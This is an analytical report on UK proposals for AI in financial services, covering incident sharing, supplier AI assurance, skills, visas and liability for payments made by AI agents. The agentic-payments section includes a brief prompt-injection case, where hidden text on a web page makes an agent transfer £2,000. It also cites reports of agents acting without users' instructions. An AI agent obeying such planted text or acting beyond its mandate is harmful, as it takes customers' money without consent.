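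A model or cloud failure could also affect banks through another industry. If an AI fault disrupted electricity or telephone networks, card payments would stop even at banks whose own systems were working. Rees and Dhawan cited Mythos as an example of "critical coordination gaps" and proposed a cross-sector AI Risk and Resilience Taskforce.

In the taskforce, public authorities and companies would have mapped how AI risks could spread among finance, energy, telecoms and digital infrastructure. They would then have used the map to rehearse failures that hit several industries at once, and to check whether existing emergency plans would work. The champions wanted the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to work on the taskforce with the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute.

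The mapping is the more original part. A bank knows its own suppliers but may not know that its electricity company and its telephone network both use the same AI model to detect faults. No financial regulator can require an electricity company to disclose that. A body with members from each industry could compile this information, although companies would hesitate to share their weak points unless the information was kept secret.

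The proposal was not one of the ten recommendations, so the government did not clearly accept it in July. Within days, ministers abolished the science department, which the champions had suggested could lead the mapping.

The industry and the financial authorities arranged exercises for late 2026 that cover some of the rehearsal work, but these do not replace a joint exercise with energy and telecoms companies, whose failures banks cannot repair. The champions were open to an existing group taking on the work, so the Cabinet Office, which now has the AI Security Institute, could adopt the idea without creating a new taskforce.

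## Incident sharing, supplier checks and skills

Recommendation 5 asks the financial industry to share its AI incidents and near misses. The main obstacle is that banks are as reluctant to show their weaknesses to each other as to companies in other industries. Recommendations 6, 7 and 8, on supplier checks and training, also rely heavily on firms acting voluntarily. Recommendation 9 depends on the government, because only the government can change the visa rules.

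### What firms would report

Rees and Dhawan proposed a repository for incidents, near misses and "unintended positive consequences", but did not define any of these terms. Suppose a supplier updates a lender's credit model and the new version refuses twice as many applicants. This is an incident if the lender sends out the refusals, or a near miss if an employee notices the jump and stops the letters in time. An unintended positive consequence might be an update that also catches a new kind of fraud.

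Reports of near misses would probably be the most useful, because the authorities may never hear of them otherwise. Firms must already tell the financial regulators about certain incidents and about anything else the regulators would reasonably expect to know. They must also report many personal data breaches to the ICO within 72 hours. But a lender that stopped the letters may not have to report anything, even though forty other lenders are about to receive the same update.

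| | Compulsory reporting | Proposed repository |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Mainly serious incidents | Incidents, near misses and unexpected benefits |
| Who receives the report | A regulator | An industry body, perhaps CMORG |
| Firm's name | Known to the regulator | Hidden from other firms |
| Purpose | Supervision and, if necessary, enforcement | Learning |
| Cost of staying silent | A possible penalty | None |

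Compulsory reporting gives the authorities a fuller count of incidents. EU financial firms have to report major technology incidents, and *EU's First DORA Review Finds One-Third of Financial ICT Incidents Spread Across Borders* (Sikder, 2026) puts the total in the first annual review at 3,383. Only 10% were cyber incidents, so a repository that concentrated on attacks would miss most incidents. But firms dislike the paperwork. AFME, a trade body for Europe's wholesale financial markets, wants the UK to cut its proposed incident reporting frameworks from five to one, so its members may not welcome another.

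The champions wanted the repository's lessons to be "unattributed to firms" but did not explain how to achieve this. A small team could take a firm's report, question the firm in confidence, write a version without its name, and then destroy the record of who sent it. Removing the name may not be enough, because most people in the industry could identify "a Yorkshire building society whose chatbot handles bereavements". The team could write "a lender" instead, or wait until several firms had reported the same fault, but this would make the report less specific or delay it.

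Sharing the supplier's name is harder. Other lenders need to know which model went wrong, but a firm's contract may forbid it from telling them. If the supplier has only two British customers, naming the supplier also nearly identifies the firm.

### What makes pilots report their mistakes

Aviation has dealt with the same problem for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

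The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a national reporting scheme. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to collect the reports instead. NASA's staff remove the names and send the identifying part of the form back to the pilot.

The FAA also gives pilots a reason to report. It will not fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional breach of the rules if the pilot reported it within ten days and has had no other breach in the past five years. Crimes and aircraft accidents do not qualify. Pilots and other aviation workers have filed more than two million reports. Britain has a similar scheme, CHIRP, which an independent charity runs alongside compulsory reporting to the Civil Aviation Authority.

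Pilots therefore report when the recipient cannot punish them, when reporting protects them, and when they can see somebody uses the information. They keep quiet if they fear the details will identify them or that nothing will change.

Banks have weaker incentives than pilots to report incidents. A pilot can fill in a form alone and may save their own life by making flying safer. A bank's report would probably go through its lawyers, and it would mainly benefit the bank's competitors. Under the Senior Managers Regime, the executive who approved the report might also be creating evidence against themselves.

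The champions did not ask the regulators for anything like the FAA's promise. The FCA and the PRA could agree not to punish a firm over a near miss it reported promptly, unless the firm acted deliberately. They should not extend this to incidents that cost customers money, because those customers may need the regulator's help to get it back.

### Is CMORG the right host?

Rees and Dhawan suggested that the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) might support the repository. The group already does similar work. UK Finance, the banking trade association, says part of CMORG's job is to share information quickly during an incident and spread the lessons afterwards. Oakes (2025), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, praised CMORG's system for alerting firms to a live incident and its procedure for reconnecting a firm safely afterwards. In 2024 CMORG rehearsed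 a failure so severe that the whole sector would have to shut down and restart.

The Bank and UK Finance jointly chair CMORG (*David Postings speech at the CMORG conference*), and the PRA is part of the Bank, so a lender could reasonably worry that anything it admitted to CMORG would reach its supervisor. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) suggests that public bodies keep their supervisory and coordinating roles separate so that members trust the arrangement enough to share information.

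CMORG could solve this by having another organisation receive the reports and share only anonymous versions with it. One candidate is the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which firms already exchange warnings about cyberattacks. According to UK Finance, the center helped CMORG's AI Taskforce review guidance on the risks of generative AI. CMORG would also need to reach beyond the large firms whose executives shape its work, since a small lender is less likely to have staff who can spot a fault without a warning.

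CMORG did not appear to have launched a repository by early December 2026, and Business Quarter was still describing it as a proposal in late November. The closest existing equivalent is a forum that the Bank of England set up in July. The Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) explains that systemically important banks and market infrastructure companies meet there to share their experience of using frontier AI for cyber defence. The Bank publishes the main themes for everyone else.

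The forum could help a small bank protect itself against hackers, but it does not cover credit models that wrongly turn people down. The FCA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre also attend. Firms may be much less happy to discuss a mistake that harmed customers in front of regulators than to discuss their defences.

Speed will matter too. In June CMORG warned that firms might need to fix software flaws in days rather than weeks because AI helps attackers exploit them sooner (A&O Shearman, *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience*, 2026). A repository that took three months to anonymise a report would be useful for training but too slow for urgent warnings.

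### One audit instead of a hundred questionnaires

In recommendation 6, the champions asked the industry to explore a common scheme for checking suppliers' AI. A qualified assessor would test a supplier against agreed standards, for example on transparency, cybersecurity, reliability and data protection. Banks could rely on the resulting certificate for basic checks, and regulators might later accept it as evidence that a bank had done those checks. Each bank would remain responsible for how it used the supplier's AI.

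Rees and Dhawan compared the scheme to SOC 2, a type of audit that many technology companies buy to reassure their customers. A company can show the same report to hundreds of customers. An American accountancy body sets the criteria. An independent accountant always examines security, and the company can choose to add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the company's controls were well designed on a particular date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For example, if the company promises to cut off departing employees' access within a day, the auditor checks the records of a sample of leavers.

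As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 firms each spend 40 hours assessing each of the same 20 suppliers, a total of 80,000 hours. If a common scheme's assessor instead spent 400 hours on each supplier, and each firm spent ten hours per supplier reading the findings and checking them against its own plans, the total would fall to 28,000 hours.

| | Separate checks | Common scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' own work | 2,000 × 40 = 80,000 hours | 2,000 × 10 = 20,000 hours |
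| Shared audits | None | 20 × 400 = 8,000 hours |
| Total | 80,000 hours | 28,000 hours |

The scheme would save 52,000 hours, or 65%, and each supplier would deal with one assessor instead of answering 100 questionnaires. But the saving depends on how far firms trust the certificate. If firms still spent 36 hours on each supplier because they feared a supervisor would ask to see their own checks, the scheme would save nothing. The regulators' attitude therefore matters from the start, although the champions expected regulators to become involved later.

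AI is also harder to audit than the controls in a SOC 2 report. A rule about departing employees may stay the same for years, but a supplier can replace its model a month after the assessment, and the test results would then be out of date. A certificate should name the version tested and lapse when the supplier makes a major change. It also cannot cover every use, because a model that summarises meetings well enough may be dangerous when a bank uses it to decide complaints.

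Common testing and certification has some support. At a workshop in October 2025, OSFI, Canada's banking regulator, asked participants what would most strengthen resilience against risks from outside suppliers, and let them choose two answers. Common testing and certification received 44%, behind new legislation for AI suppliers at 52% and ahead of mandatory incident reporting at 4%.

The British scheme did not appear to have started by early December 2026. The champions wanted its designers to use firms' existing assessments as a benchmark. BizTech (2025) describes CC4AI, an international project to develop common AI controls so that financial firms don't have to rebuild their compliance frameworks for each new provider. Adopting an existing standard would be quicker than writing a British one, and global suppliers would be more likely to cooperate.

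### When the certificate is wrong

A shared certificate reduces duplicated work, but the duplication also gives some protection. Suppose one supplier's model has a serious flaw, and each bank's own check has a 10% chance of missing it. If 100 banks check separately, about ten will buy the flawed model without knowing. If they all rely on one more thorough assessor, with a 5% chance of missing the flaw, the average number of banks that buy it falls from ten to five.

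Despite that lower average, the shared certificate carries a 5% chance that all 100 banks are affected by the flaw and a 95% chance that none are. If the separate checks are independent, the chance that all 100 miss the flaw is practically zero. An individual bank may prefer the certificate because it halves that bank's own risk, but the Bank of England has to worry about 100 banks failing in the same way on the same day.

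Real checks are less independent than this, because many banks send suppliers similar questionnaires and believe the answers. Banks that find a flaw may also keep it to themselves. The present system is therefore weaker than the example suggests, though it still gives more than one person a chance to notice a flaw.

Before the 2008 crisis, investors around the world relied on the same credit ratings, which were far too generous to mortgage securities. The companies selling those securities had paid for the ratings. A supplier that pays its own AI assessor would create a similar conflict of interest. Banks could instead pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the assessors.

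Banks should also keep testing the models behind their most important services, even if those models are certified. If one bank found a fault in a certified model and reported it to the incident repository, the assessor could suspend the certificate and warn the other 99. Without incident sharing, the other banks could keep relying on the certificate long after one bank had found the fault.

### How short of skills is the sector?

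The Financial Services Skills Commission is an employer-led body that represents about 50 firms with almost 300,000 employees. Its *Annual Skills Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey that 32 members answered in November 2025. Demand for AI and machine-learning skills had risen at 94% of these members, and supply at 66%. The Commission treats the difference, 28 percentage points, as the skills gap. The gap was wider for cyber security, at 31 points, and widest for adaptability, at 47.

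These figures show that many firms feel short of skills, but not how many people they lack. A bank that needs one more AI engineer counts the same as a bank that needs 500. The firms listed software engineers, data scientists and cyber specialists among the jobs they found hard to fill, along with underwriters and actuaries, so even a successful campaign to train AI experts would leave some vacancies open.

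The Treasury commissioned the Financial Services Skills Commission's *A Workforce Transformed* (2026), and Lloyds helped to support it. The Commission estimated that about 452,000 of the sector's 784,000 highly skilled workers would leave by 2035. Most of this is ordinary turnover. About 125,000 would retire, 47,000 would stop working for other reasons and 280,000 would move to other industries. The Commission also expected almost 100,000 graduates and 65,000 apprentices to join highly skilled roles over the same period.

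The estimate also assumes that the workforce stays at around one million. If AI allowed the sector to shrink by a tenth, with the same mix of jobs, it would need about 78,000 fewer highly skilled people. The estimate is a reasonable guide to how many people a stable sector would have to recruit, but it does not show how large a shortage AI will cause.

### What firms promise in the Skills Compact

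In recommendation 7, the champions asked the Treasury and the Skills Commission to persuade firms to join the Financial Services Skills Compact. In 2025, before the Treasury appointed the champions, the Financial Services Skills Commission's *Letter from FSSC to Economic Secretary* proposed a steering group to develop the Compact. The Compact launched on 13 July 2026, one day before the Adoption Plan. HM Treasury's *Financial Services Skills Compact* (2026) lists 22 signatories at the launch, including Barclays, HSBC UK, NatWest and Lloyds. Starling is not on the list, although Rees was about to urge other firms to join. Firms can sign at any time, so Starling may have joined since.

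Claire Tunley, the Commission's chief executive, said the early signatories' commitments would benefit at least a quarter of a million employees, according to FinTech Global's *Can the Skills Compact keep UK finance globally competitive?* (2026). The pledge that firms sign, *Financial Services Skills Compact*, contains four promises:

- Train the whole UK workforce in AI and other critical skills over a rolling three-year period.
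- Maintain or increase structured ways in for new recruits, such as apprenticeships.
- Make one senior executive responsible for closing skills gaps.
- Publish progress every year.

The training promise is less demanding than it sounds. An employee counts as "upskilled" after at least one piece of training in AI or another skill the firm has chosen. The training must be voluntary for regulatory purposes, deliberately chosen and meaningful, but there is no minimum length. A cashier who takes one short course in coaching, and none in AI, could count as upskilled for three years. In the November 2025 survey, 70% of employees had completed some optional learning within six months. Not all of it would have been in a critical skill, but many firms may get close to 100% upskilled without changing much.

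Under the recruitment promise, firms choose which routes to report and express the result as a percentage of their workforce, so a shrinking firm can keep the promise while hiring fewer young people. For example, a bank with 60,000 employees that recruits 600 graduates a year has a rate of 1.0%. If it cuts its workforce to 50,000 and its graduate intake to 500, the rate is still 1.0%.

The Compact sets no penalty for missing a target, but the Commission will name every signatory in an annual public report. Firms had until 30 November 2026 to submit their starting figures, and the first data that could show a change are due a year later.

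### Training people for jobs that may disappear

The 32 firms in the Commission's survey reported 5% fewer employees in 2025 than in 2024, mainly because of cuts at larger banks and insurers. Official figures for the whole sector show a 4% fall in the year to September 2025. That is a large drop for an industry whose employment had been roughly stable for 25 years.

AI was probably one cause, but the figures do not separate its effect from that of weak economic growth, ordinary automation and restructuring. The same firms hired 3% more people than the year before, often for technology jobs, and were less likely to replace those who left. They took on 5% more apprentices and 2% fewer graduates. The evidence from 2025 therefore fits a sector that was changing its mix of staff as it shrank, and does not yet show young people losing access to jobs there.

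In its May 2026 report, the Commission expected AI to automate between 30% and 50% of the tasks in most roles. This need not cut jobs by the same proportion, since a bank can use the time saved to serve more customers. But one firm told the researchers that it would "absolutely be a smaller organisation", and several did not know what work they would give beginners once AI did the routine tasks. A bank that stops hiring beginners saves money now, but in ten years it may have nobody experienced enough to check its AI.

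Some groups face more risk than others. Women hold many of the administrative jobs that AI can automate first, and their share of the sector's workforce had already fallen from 51% in 2004 to 42.6% in 2025. Contact centres are mostly outside London, often in places with fewer other employers. Participants at meetings in Edinburgh and Cardiff expected these centres to need fewer people.

Training for software developers is hard to plan. Firms found developers hard to recruit in November 2025, but the Commission's report estimates that more than half of a bank programmer's tasks could be automated. AI has become much better at programming since then. A three-year course in today's programming methods could be a poor investment, while experience in testing and correcting AI's work may remain useful.

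These problems make recommendation 8, the sector-wide skills plan, more important than the Compact. Rees and Dhawan wanted the plan to cover every region, to include schools and universities as well as employers, and to reach boards, specialists and front-line staff. A useful plan would also cover retraining people for different jobs, which costs far more than a short course. Only 44% of the surveyed firms were retraining people in 2025, and some had paused or ended their programmes because the training took too long or there were too few experts to teach it.

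The Treasury had already asked the Commission for an action plan, with costs and benefits where appropriate. The plan is due by early 2027.

### Signs that a voluntary scheme is failing

A voluntary scheme can continue for years with a website and a committee but have very little effect. Organisers could publish figures that would show whether their scheme is failing.

| Scheme | Warning sign | Figures to publish |
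|---|---|---|
| Incident repository | Few reports, mostly from the same firms, or more successes than mistakes | Reports each year by size of firm and type of event |
| Supplier assurance | Banks still send certified suppliers their full questionnaires, or no supplier ever fails | Hours saved, and the number of certificates refused or withdrawn |
| Skills Compact | Training reaches 100% while firms report the same shortages and retrain nobody | Hours of training, and how many people moved into new jobs |

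A rise in reports to the repository may mean that firms trust the scheme more, not that their AI has become worse, so a target for fewer reports would encourage firms not to report. Near misses should be much more common than serious incidents. If the compulsory system recorded 50 serious AI failures in a year and the repository received ten near misses, firms would almost certainly be withholding reports.

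### Visas for specialists and their families

The champions also wanted the Treasury and the Home Office to make it easier for financial firms to recruit AI specialists from abroad. They suggested simpler procedures for highly skilled applicants, lower costs and less paperwork. They mentioned the Global Talent visa in particular. This visa is for leaders and potential leaders in fields such as science and digital technology, and does not tie the holder to one employer.

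Their most specific complaint was about families. According to feedback the champions received, the process suits the main applicant but is slower and more complicated for partners and children, and can delay when a partner can start work. A Global Talent holder's partner can generally work once they have their own visa, so faster decisions might solve much of the problem without a change in the law. An AI engineer choosing between London and New York may care more about a partner losing six months' salary than about the engineer's own application.

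At 2025 rates, a couple with two children would have paid about £18,000 in health surcharges for a five-year stay, on top of application fees. A large bank can refund this to someone it badly wants to hire, but a start-up may not be able to. Lower charges would therefore help smaller firms more, though the Treasury would lose some revenue.

Rees and Dhawan did not estimate how many specialists the sector had failed to recruit because of visas, so it is hard to judge how much these changes would achieve. The changes would do little for the far larger number of underwriters, managers and front-line staff who need to learn to use AI. But for a bank that needs a few experts this year, recruiting abroad is much quicker than waiting for the education system to produce them.

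The champions wrote only that the reforms "could include" these changes, so the Home Office could honour the government's acceptance of the recommendation without making any particular one of them. It is unclear whether the Home Office has acted since. The clearest evidence would be an amendment to the Immigration Rules, a cut in fees or a published target for deciding family members' applications, any of them dated after 14 July 2026.

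## Payments made by AI agents

The champions' tenth recommendation is a "trust framework" for agentic payments, meaning payments that an AI agent starts on behalf of a person or firm. It would settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake, how a bank can identify the agent it is dealing with, and which technical standards everyone should use. In mid-2026, few financial firms expected to let their own agents start payments within a year, but customers can use agents of their own. Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026) relayed an Axios report in October that major American banks had found unauthorised outside agents in customers' accounts, some of them apparently acting without the user's instructions.

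### One purchase from instruction to dispute

Suppose a man gives an AI agent a mandate, or instruction, to buy a washing machine for no more than £400. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, the main UK law on electronic payments, he has authorised a payment only if he consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the way he agreed with his bank. A mandate could count as consent to a series. But under their terms, banks generally expect customers to approve payments in an app or enter card details, and he gave his mandate by typing it into another company's chatbot.

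The agent then compares sellers and picks one. It may also track prices and manage the checkout and delivery (Freshfields, 2026). The agent may miss warning signs that a person might notice, such as a shop with no address or prices that are too good to be true. The Competition and Markets Authority confirmed in March 2026 that ordinary consumer law still applies to such purchases, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

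The agent can pay in two main ways, by card or through open banking. For card payments, the card network replaces the card number with a token made for that agent, and the customer can set a spending limit on the token. With open banking, a regulated payment initiation company tells the customer's bank to transfer the money. Addleshaw Goddard note that the company needs the customer's explicit consent. Buckingham Capital Consulting explain that the customer usually asks for one particular payment and then authenticates it.

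The authentication rules are the part of the law most clearly based on the assumption that a human approves the payment. "Strong customer authentication" requires two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the approval must also apply to one exact amount and one payee. The man can meet these requirements if the agent stops at the checkout and asks him to approve £389 to a named shop. If he wants it to buy overnight when the price drops, he will be asleep and unable to approve the payment. Banks can skip the check for payees a customer has marked as trusted, or for identical repeat payments, but neither exception suits an agent that picks a new shop each time.

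The bank also runs its own checks. Its fraud model may flag a purchase at 3am from an unfamiliar shop, although this is normal behaviour for an agent. The bank warns the payer if the name given for a transfer does not match the account, but an agent might go ahead anyway. If the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has tricked the customer, it can delay a transfer for up to 72 hours while it contacts the customer. However, the customer may never have heard of the shop and so may not be able to tell the bank much about the payment.

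A card payment usually reaches the seller's bank within a few days, and the card networks have procedures for reversing it. A UK bank transfer normally arrives within seconds, and the customer cannot cancel it. If a customer disputes either kind of payment, their bank has to show that the payment was properly authenticated, and a record that someone used the customer's details does not always prove consent. The best evidence of what the customer agreed to is their conversation with the agent, which the agent's maker holds and the bank has not seen.

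### The rules on refunds

If a customer did not authorise a payment, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss if someone misused their card or login details. They bear the whole loss only if they acted fraudulently, or if they deliberately or through gross negligence failed to protect those details. If the bank did not require strong authentication when it should have, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently.

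If the customer did authorise the payment, the loss is normally theirs. The main exception, in force since October 2024, covers consumers whom a fraudster tricks into making a UK bank transfer. Banks must reimburse them up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days, and can deduct an excess of up to £100. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. Customers who were grossly negligent can lose this protection unless they were vulnerable. The protection does not cover card payments or disputes with genuine sellers.

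Who bears the loss therefore depends on whether the customer authorised the payment, which is much harder to establish when an agent made it. Malcolm Dowden, an AI lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026), called this a key problem, because nobody can allocate the loss until they know whether the agent exceeded its authority.

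### The agent spends too much

In the first case, the agent buys a £650 machine because the reviews are better. A £400 limit on the card token would have blocked the payment, but the man mentioned his budget only in the conversation.

He can argue that he never consented to a £650 payment. The regulations do not divide a payment into authorised and unauthorised parts, so if he is right, the bank owes him the full £650 and he presumably has to give up the machine. The bank can reply that he gave the agent the means to pay and that the payment instruction was valid. If the bank is right, he has spent £250 more than he meant to.

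Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, raised the underlying problem of liability in his Mansion House speech in July. A human agent who exceeds their authority can become responsible for what they did, but software has no legal personality. If the law treats an AI agent as a tool, its user may be liable for everything it does.

Consumer law offers a simpler remedy. The man can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery and get a refund, though he may have to pay to return a heavy machine. This right does not cover hotel bookings or tickets for a particular date, so an agent that overspends on a holiday could cost him much more.

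### A fake shop deceives the agent

In the second case, the agent stays within budget but pays £380 to a shop that does not exist. If the agent used a credit card, the customer should get the £380 back, because the lender shares the seller's liability for items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. That protection could fail if the agent's maker took his money and then paid the shop, because the law requires a direct link between customer, lender and seller. If the agent used a debit card, he would have to rely on the card network's rules for reversing payments.

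The case is hardest if the man paid by bank transfer. The reimbursement rules cover a fraudster who deceives a *consumer* into paying. If the agent showed the man the fake shop and he approved it, the fraudster deceived him too, and he should get at least £280, with each bank paying £140. If the agent chose and paid without showing him anything, the fraudster deceived only the software, and he may have no claim. He could argue that deceiving his agent amounts to deceiving him. This seems the fairer reading, but the rules were not written with that situation in mind.

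### An attacker takes the agent over

In the third case, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page. The agent follows it and transfers £2,000 from the man's account to the attacker. The man did not consent, so the payment looks unauthorised and his bank should refund between £1,965 and £2,000. The bank might refuse if he had given the agent his banking password despite warnings not to, because it could call that gross negligence.

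The bank can then try to recover the money from the company that ran the agent. If that company is a regulated payment initiation company and was at fault, the regulations require it to compensate the bank. If it is an unregulated chatbot maker, the bank has to rely on a contract or make a court claim.

| Case | Who probably bears the loss | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Agent spends £650 on a £400 budget | The customer bears the extra £250, unless he returns the machine or the bank has to refund him | Whether a limit set only in conversation restricts his consent |
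| Fake shop deceives the agent into a £380 transfer | The banks bear £280 or more if the reimbursement rules apply, and otherwise the customer bears £380 | Whether deceiving an agent counts as deceiving its user |
| Attacker makes the agent transfer £2,000 | The bank bears at least £1,965 | Whether the customer was grossly negligent, and whether the agent's maker must repay the bank |

The second and third cases can be almost impossible to tell apart. A page that falsely claims to be the manufacturer's official shop deceives the agent, while a page with hidden text instructing the agent to pay takes it over. Both involve misleading text on a website, which the criminal may have deleted before anyone investigates. Yet the customer could lose everything in one case and at most £35 in the other.

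### The champions' three requirements

Rees and Dhawan wanted the framework to include:

- liability rules and ways to settle disputes, so that it is clear who is accountable when an agent makes a payment
- "Know Your Agent" checks, a standard way to identify and verify AI agents
- common technical standards, so that one company's agents can authenticate themselves to another company's systems

They also asked that the work draw on lessons from fraud in today's payments.

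"Know Your Agent" takes its name from the "know your customer" checks that banks make before opening an account. A useful check would establish who runs the agent, whom it is acting for, what it may do and whether the customer has withdrawn permission. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review called for the person and the agent to have separate identities, and for the agent to have limited authority that the person could revoke. They add that the UK does not yet define agent identity, and that the review raised concerns that the market would produce incompatible standards.

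These checks would stop a criminal's software from posing as a well-known agent. They would not stop a properly identified agent from making a mistake, such as buying the £650 washing machine, and would do little to stop a genuine agent that an attacker controls. The bank would also need to see the limits the customer had set.

### What the payment industry has built

The industry began introducing systems for payments by AI agents without waiting for the champions. GLEIF, the foundation that runs a worldwide system of identity codes for companies, describes in *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) how major payment networks, banks and technology companies are letting agents find services, negotiate access to data and pay.

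Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses mandates that the customer signs digitally. A mandate sets conditions, such as a maximum price, or covers the final basket if the customer is there to approve it. OpenAI and Stripe's protocol from the same month gives the seller a payment token that only that seller can use, up to a maximum amount. Visa and Mastercard have systems for recognising approved agents. In March 2026 Visa launched its Agentic Ready programme, with the UK in the first phase, and Stripe launched another protocol for payments between machines, according to The Payments Association.

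| Champions' requirement | What the industry's systems offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Liability and disputes | Signed records of what the customer agreed to, and card networks' dispute procedures | They cannot change who is liable under UK law |
| Know Your Agent | Registration or digital signatures for approved agents | One identity that every bank and shop accepts |
| Common technical standards | Several published protocols | Agreement on how they work together |

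A signed mandate would help a great deal in the first case, because it would prove that the man set a £400 limit. But a small shop may not be able to afford to support four protocols, and a customer whose agent uses the wrong one might be unable to buy there. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, named this fragmentation, consent and liability as some of the biggest issues, in remarks quoted by Pinsent Masons.

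Mastercard's UK launch was narrower than Reeves's announcement suggested. She said in her Mansion House speech that Mastercard had chosen the UK as the first place in Europe for its new agentic payment tools, techUK reported. *Helping the UK get AI-ready* (Forbes, 2026), Mastercard's own account, describes a test environment called Proto, due to open in the UK in August. Retailers can use it to check whether agents can discover their products and whether their plans for handling disputes would work. Mastercard also announced three agents of its own, for shopping, signing up retailers and disputes.

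Shoppers in Europe could already use Mastercard's Agent Pay, which completes purchases through an agent. Electronic Payments International reported that Santander and Mastercard had made Europe's first live payment by an AI agent. In June, *Europe is Building the Foundations for Trusted Agentic Commerce* (van de Walle, 2026) described the service as limited to "controlled, consent-based scenarios". Proto could provide evidence on technical standards and disputes, but it cannot show who would bear a loss under UK law.

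### The Treasury's consultation

HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) opened on 14 July and, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *UK payment services regulation 2026* (2026), closed on 6 October. Agentic payments were a small part of the consultation, which also covered stablecoins, open banking and the split of responsibilities between legislation and FCA rules. The Treasury acknowledged that the 2017 regulations predate modern AI and "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI".

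Question 15 was about how the regulations need to adapt to agentic payments. Its examples were authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments, which cover the first and third cases well. They did not include the reimbursement rules for people tricked into paying, so the case of the deceived agent could be overlooked unless respondents raised the subject.

Two other parts of the consultation could matter as much. The government has already committed to removing the detailed law on strong customer authentication so that the FCA can write more flexible rules. Those rules could let a customer authenticate once for a mandate with a price limit and an end date, instead of authenticating each purchase. The Treasury also plans to give payment companies a new right to set up a customer's mandate for a series of bank transfers of varying amounts. That would give agents an alternative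 to cards, but it would also let a hijacked agent make more than one payment.

The Treasury did not appear to have published its response by early December 2026, and the rules had not changed. The champions deserve little credit for the consultation itself. The FCA's priorities for 2026 already included working with the Treasury on whether rules should change for agentic payments, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*.

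### What the FCA expects in the meantime

The FCA announced plans in October for a framework on AI agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The framework would address many of the same issues as recommendation 10, but a regulator would lead the work.

According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA said in its November statement that firms should work out how they will recognise an agent, what it may do and how its user can get help. They should also consider whether to accept payments from agents at all. A technology company may need authorisation if its agent provides payment services, whatever the company calls itself. The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, technology companies and policymakers.

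Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA suggests consumers approve each transaction or set limits in advance, and find out what protection they have if something goes wrong. The first suggestion is sound, but the second is hard to act on, since even a lawyer could not give the man with the washing machine a firm answer in two of the three cases.

### Would CFIT be a neutral host?

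Rees and Dhawan suggested that the Centre for Finance, Innovation and Technology (CFIT) might bring the industry together. CFIT is an independent body, set up with £5.5 million of initial public funding, that forms coalitions of firms, regulators and government to work on a particular problem. FF News' *CFIT Secures Huge Vote of Confidence with New Public and Private Funding* (2026) reports that the Treasury gave it another £1 million in April 2026 to last until March 2027.

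The champions called CFIT "neutral", but its partners include Mastercard, HSBC, NatWest and Lloyds, Dhawan's employer. All four could gain or lose from the liability rules. CFIT may still be a good place to agree technical standards, where its partners' expertise is useful, but it would need to include consumer groups and smaller payment companies before anyone discussed who should pay for mistakes.

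CFIT did not appear to have started a coalition on agentic payments by early December. Its latest coalition, announced in June (CFIT, 2026), aims to let people who need support to manage their money make everyday payments themselves, with help from a trusted third party. That work could apply to AI agents, because it also has to define how much authority a customer gives to someone else.

### Standards first or law first?

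The champions wanted industry to develop the standards first, with legislation "where appropriate". UK Finance (2025) had similarly warned against premature rules and asked regulators to concentrate on specific points of uncertainty. The argument that detailed rules soon go out of date is strong for agent payments, because several protocols are still competing. The payment company GoCardless, which is in the FCA's Live Testing scheme, argued that identity, consent and the ability to revoke permission must come before adoption, because they separate an agent "acting on your behalf" from one "acting instead of you".

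Open banking is the best evidence against relying on voluntary standards for agentic payments. It became a common system largely because the competition authority ordered the nine largest banks and building societies in 2017 to build a standard technical gateway and pay for a body to maintain it. Voluntary standards have less force than such an order. Even with the order, participants at Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) thought open banking had stalled, partly because standards were fragmented and institutions were reluctant to share their systems, and they saw similar signs in agentic payments.

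Industry standards also cannot settle who is liable. Banks, card networks and AI companies would each prefer someone else to bear the loss, and a private agreement between them cannot take away a customer's legal right to a refund. The liability rule affects what firms build. If banks had to refund an agent's overspending, they would soon insist on spending limits that their systems could check, but they would have much less reason to do so if customers bore the loss.

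The government and regulators should therefore settle liability first and leave most of the technical work to industry. Two short rules would settle much of the liability question. A payment would be unauthorised if it broke a limit that the customer had set and could prove, and deceiving a customer's agent would count as deceiving the customer. Banks could reasonably object that they would be paying for faults in software they neither chose nor inspected, and some might refuse agents altogether. To prevent that, the law would also have to let banks recover the money from the agent's maker when its software was at fault.

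Any change to the regulations needs secondary legislation, and the FCA would have to consult on rules of its own, so customers may wait a year or more for clear answers. Until then, the man buying a washing machine would be safest setting his £400 limit on the card token, approving the final purchase himself and using a credit card.
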